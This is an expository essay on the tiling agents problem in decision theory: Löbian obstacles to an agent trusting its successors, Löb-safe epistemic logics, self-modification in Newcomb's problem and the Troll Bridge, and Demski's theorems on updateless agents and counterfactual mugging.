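The 2013 draft discusses constructions in which the chain never ends. One of them, due to Fallenstein, uses systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. In a simple version, each Tₙ is PA plus the axiom "if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The diagonal lemma lets these axioms refer to one another. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove the "if" part for any particular n by a finite check. Every Tₙ then proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so an agent that reasons in Tₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

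The drawback is that no agent in the chain can prove that the chain goes on forever, because that would require proving that ZFC is consistent, which none of these systems can do. An agent cannot rule out that some later number encodes a contradiction in ZFC, at which point the sequence would drop back to PA. The agents also vouch only for each other's consistency, so they can pursue only "nothing goes wrong" goals.

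Another construction, called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system T. The language of T contains a symbol κ for a number whose value nobody specifies. For every formula φ(κ), T has the axiom

if T proves φ(κ) and κ > 0, then φ(κ−1).

These axioms are trivially true when κ is 0, so the theorems of T are all true when κ is 0. This makes the axioms true when κ is 1, so the theorems are true in that case too, and so on for every number.

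Now suppose an agent acts only if T proves that the action is safe for κ steps, and that building a copy with the same rule takes one safe step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent can conclude from the copy's proof of safety for κ steps that the copy's action is safe for κ−1 steps. Adding the step spent building the copy gives κ safe steps, so the agent approves the copy. But T cannot prove κ > 0, so the agent never proves outright that its successor's theorems are true. This method also requires restating the agent's goals as a countdown, such as staying safe for κ steps.

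An agent that completely trusts its successors could also put off a task forever. Suppose there is an endless line of agents, each of which can press a button or leave it to the next, and each needs only a proof that someone will eventually press it. If every agent trusts the next one's proofs, each can leave the button alone, and nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

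Recent work has not removed the obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts provably safe successors but cannot prove itself safe, and changes the program's rule slightly so that it can trust itself again. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and accepts approximate trust over a limited number of steps instead.

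### Giving up introspection

Löb's theorem is also a problem for the usual logics of knowledge and belief, where □ becomes K ("the agent knows") or B ("the agent believes"). Ahrenbach (2024) points out in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the proof works for any such operator if the agent can reason about self-referential sentences and the derivability conditions hold. For knowledge, these conditions are that the agent knows every theorem of the logic, knows whatever follows from what it knows, and, if it knows something, knows that it knows it (positive introspection).

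The standard logics of knowledge meet all three conditions and also include the truth axiom Kφ → φ. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The standard logics of belief fail similarly, because they assume that the agent never believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. He also gives up negative introspection, the principle that an agent knows when it does not know something. He keeps the truth axiom for knowledge and the consistency of belief, and offers two logics. In the stronger, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ; in the weaker, only if it does not *know* that it fails to know φ. He shows that neither logic implies Löb's theorem.

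An agent of this kind knows that whatever it knows is true, a form of trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for an agent relying on PA proofs. But the logic does not provide a test that a program could run to check whether it knows something.

The knower paradox, an older problem, also remains even if the agent gives up introspection. Let s be the sentence "the agent does not know s", so that s ↔ ¬Ks.

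1. If s were false, the agent would know s, and by the truth axiom s would be true. So s is true.
2. Step 1 uses only the equivalence and the logic. If the agent knows the equivalence, it therefore knows s.
3. But s is true, so the agent does not know s, which contradicts step 2.

The argument does not use introspection, so it applies to both of Ahrenbach's logics. Both are consistent only if the agent never learns what s states, although he wants logics for agents that can reason about such sentences. GL avoids the paradox by omitting the truth axiom instead.

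### Would the agent replace its own rule?

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would not choose to replace it. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor makes its prediction, a causal agent would turn itself into a one-boxer, because the change would cause the predictor to fill the box.

Proof-based agents also fail this test when the predictor fills the box if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent one-boxes. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA can either keep its decision rule or rewrite itself, before the predictor reads its code, as a program that just returns "one-box".

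1. PA proves that the constant program one-boxes, and it also proves that this is provable. So PA proves that rewriting pays $1,000,000.
2. The agent's search from the best payoff down finds this proof unless it stops earlier, at a proof that rewriting pays $1,001,000 or that keeping the rule pays at least $1,000,000.
3. If PA is sound, neither of these proofs exists. Rewriting pays exactly $1,000,000, and keeping the rule in fact pays at most $1,000.
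4. The agent therefore rewrites itself.

This argument works regardless of the order in which the agent tests its options, and it also works for an agent that reasons in PA+n. But if the predictor has already read the original code, rewriting is only another way of one-boxing and no longer guarantees the million.

On the Troll Bridge, the search order matters. Suppose the agent can keep its rule, under which it tests crossing before staying, or rewrite itself as a program that just crosses. The bridge blows up if someone crosses and PA is inconsistent. The linear model gives

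| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tests rewriting first | rewrites, −10 | keeps its rule, 0 | keeps its rule, 0 |
| Agent tests keeping its rule first | keeps its rule, −10 | rewrites, +10 | rewrites, +10 |

If the agent tests rewriting first, it rewrites itself only at world 0, where the bridge blows up. PA therefore proves that rewriting yields −10, just as it proved that crossing yields −10 in the original problem. The agent keeps its rule and stays off the bridge.

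If the agent first tests the option of keeping its rule, it keeps the rule at world 0. PA then proves that the agent rewrites itself only if PA is consistent, in which case crossing is safe. So PA proves that rewriting yields +10, and the agent rewrites itself to always cross and gets +10. The troll can respond by blowing up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent. Then neither option has a single provable payoff, and the agent falls back on its default.

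The constant one-boxer gets its reward because a proof exists, which PA can confirm, whereas the constant crosser gets its reward because no proof of a contradiction exists, which PA cannot confirm. So an agent may keep a worse rule only because it cannot prove that the alternative is better. The agent in the table's first row passes the test of reflective consistency but gets 10 less than it would by rewriting itself.

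### Trust without proof

Agents that maximize expected utility do not need a proof that a successor is right. *Understanding Trust* traces this approach to Stuart Armstrong, who observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning but did not derive a positive result about trust. It is easy to see how the proof can break down. Read □A as "the agent gives A a probability of at least 90 percent". An agent that is 90 percent sure of A and 90 percent sure of A → B may be only 80 percent sure of B, so the derivability condition D2 fails. (The expected-utility agent at the Troll Bridge does not escape, because its probabilities must respect every PA proof.)

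Demski and colleagues prove three theorems about updateless agents, which judge their options by the probabilities they had before observing anything. Under each theorem's assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a complete policy specifying a response to every possible observation. The theorem assumes "policy fairness", meaning that the expected payoff depends only on outward behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that only pretends to self-modify and has the same outward behavior. The two policies have the same expected payoff under policy fairness, so the agent has no reason to prefer the modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later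 decision.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, when it is needed, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and then presses again, knowing that this is the second attempt. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red. Such an agent might want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

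The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own response. Demski and colleagues think this assumes most of what they want to prove. In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. Suppose the agent could now modify itself to take action c in some later situation.

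1. The modification is worth the same as pretending to modify itself, given that it will take c anyway. This is a stronger fairness assumption.
2. Some ordinary action now, combined with some later action, is worth at least as much. Take the best such pair.
3. The agent expects at least the value of the best pair if it takes the best ordinary action now and later takes whichever action completes the pair. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "faith in joint argmax".
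4. The agent is certain that the action completing the pair is also the one that looks best on its own in the later situation. This excludes problems like the one with the buttons.
5. The agent is certain that it will take the action that looks best on its own, because it knows its own decision procedure.
6. So an ordinary action now, with no modification, is worth at least as much as the modification.

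The agent does not need to know which action it will take later, so the result is consistent with the Vingean Principle. But each modification can change only one response and cannot trigger further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this limit considerably but not remove it, because an agent that changes itself permanently never finishes observing the consequences.

Demski and colleagues consider step 3 a weakness. The agent need not know its later action, but it must estimate that action's value as well as if it did. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz developed a framework for such reasoning in 2013, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues therefore describe their results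 as sketches and hope to build a more realistic version using logical induction.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes step 3. If the agent's estimate can fall short by up to ε, a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. For the temptation to disappear, the error must shrink to zero for all modifications together as the agent learns. A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the separate class of self-modifying actions. Every action in the newer model has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as Demski explains in his *understanding trust project update*. He considers this model an incremental improvement.

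None of these theorems covers the agent that modified itself to one-box. A provability predictor can pay different amounts to two agents that both one-box, so policy fairness fails.

By step 1, an agent that is certain crossing the bridge leads to −10 also expects −10 from turning itself into an agent that crosses. Under the assumptions, it would therefore keep its rule of refusing to cross, although crossing is safe. A theorem of this kind can show that a rule is stable even when the rule chooses badly.

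### Choosing a policy and choosing an act

Demski and colleagues write that a decision theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent". *Seeking Collaborators* describes tiling as a severe requirement that rules out many otherwise good-looking answers, if one accepts it as a requirement of consistency, which some decision theorists do not.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov proposed in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and gains the agent nothing. Causal and evidential agents refuse at that point, so before the toss they would want to rewrite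 themselves to pay. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself.

One response is that updateless decision theory identifies the best policy to have adopted before the toss, while causal and evidential decision theory identify the best act for someone who has seen heads. On this view, the agent can consistently want to become someone who pays before the toss and refuse to pay after it. Demski attributes a view like this to Daniel Herrmann, and finds similar ones in William MacAskill's criticism of functional decision theory and in Cole Wyeth's distinction between theories of action and theories of policy.

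Demski rejects this reconciliation. He argues that a decision problem must describe what an agent believes and what it can do, and must also explain how an agent with a given decision procedure could end up in that situation. He defines a decision problem as a process that takes in a decision procedure and returns a payoff. The process can use what the procedure would do in several situations, including some that never arise, but it has no access to the procedure's code. A good procedure is one that earns a high average payoff over a wide range of problems.

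With this definition, we can check whether a problem gives an agent accurate beliefs. In the Smoking Lesion, a causal agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion. If it knows this about itself, it cannot also believe that its own smoking is a sign of the lesion. Demski therefore thinks the problem, as usually told, cannot happen to that agent, so we learn little from its answer. By contrast, we can put any decision procedure into a problem like counterfactual mugging and calculate what it earns. The updateless agent earns the most on average.

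David Lewis argued against a similar requirement, because he wanted decision theory to advise agents that are slightly irrational, at least in what they know about themselves. Demski answers that someone designing an agent would not build in such flaws on purpose. He also argues that an agent is essentially a collection of decisions that serve a shared purpose, so good advice should not set one of its decisions against another.

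Demski admits that his standard has drawbacks. An updateless agent needs probabilities from before any observation, and the problem does not supply them. For an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, these probabilities may be close to arbitrary, and selecting a policy early has the same difficulty. One could also require that the agent have accurate information every time the predictor considers its choice, even hypothetically. This stricter standard favors theories that act on current beliefs, and Demski grants that it captures something meaningful too.

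The policy and the act also conflict less often than the example suggests. In a variant from *Understanding Trust*, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the practice tosses and always pay. So the best policy is to use evidence in the ordinary way except where the reward depends on what the agent would have done with different evidence.

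Demski's argument is persuasive about which agent to build, but less decisive against someone who asks only what to do after the coin lands heads. That person can accept every calculation and still point out that paying costs $10. They must also accept, though, that an agent following their advice not to pay would, before the toss, pay to stop following it. This counts somewhat against the advice, because the reward in counterfactual mugging depends only on what the agent would do.

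With the provability predictor, the agent's reason for rewriting itself is that PA can prove what the constant program does. That reason is not a criticism of how the agent acts. Demski's definition excludes this predictor because the predictor reads the agent's code.
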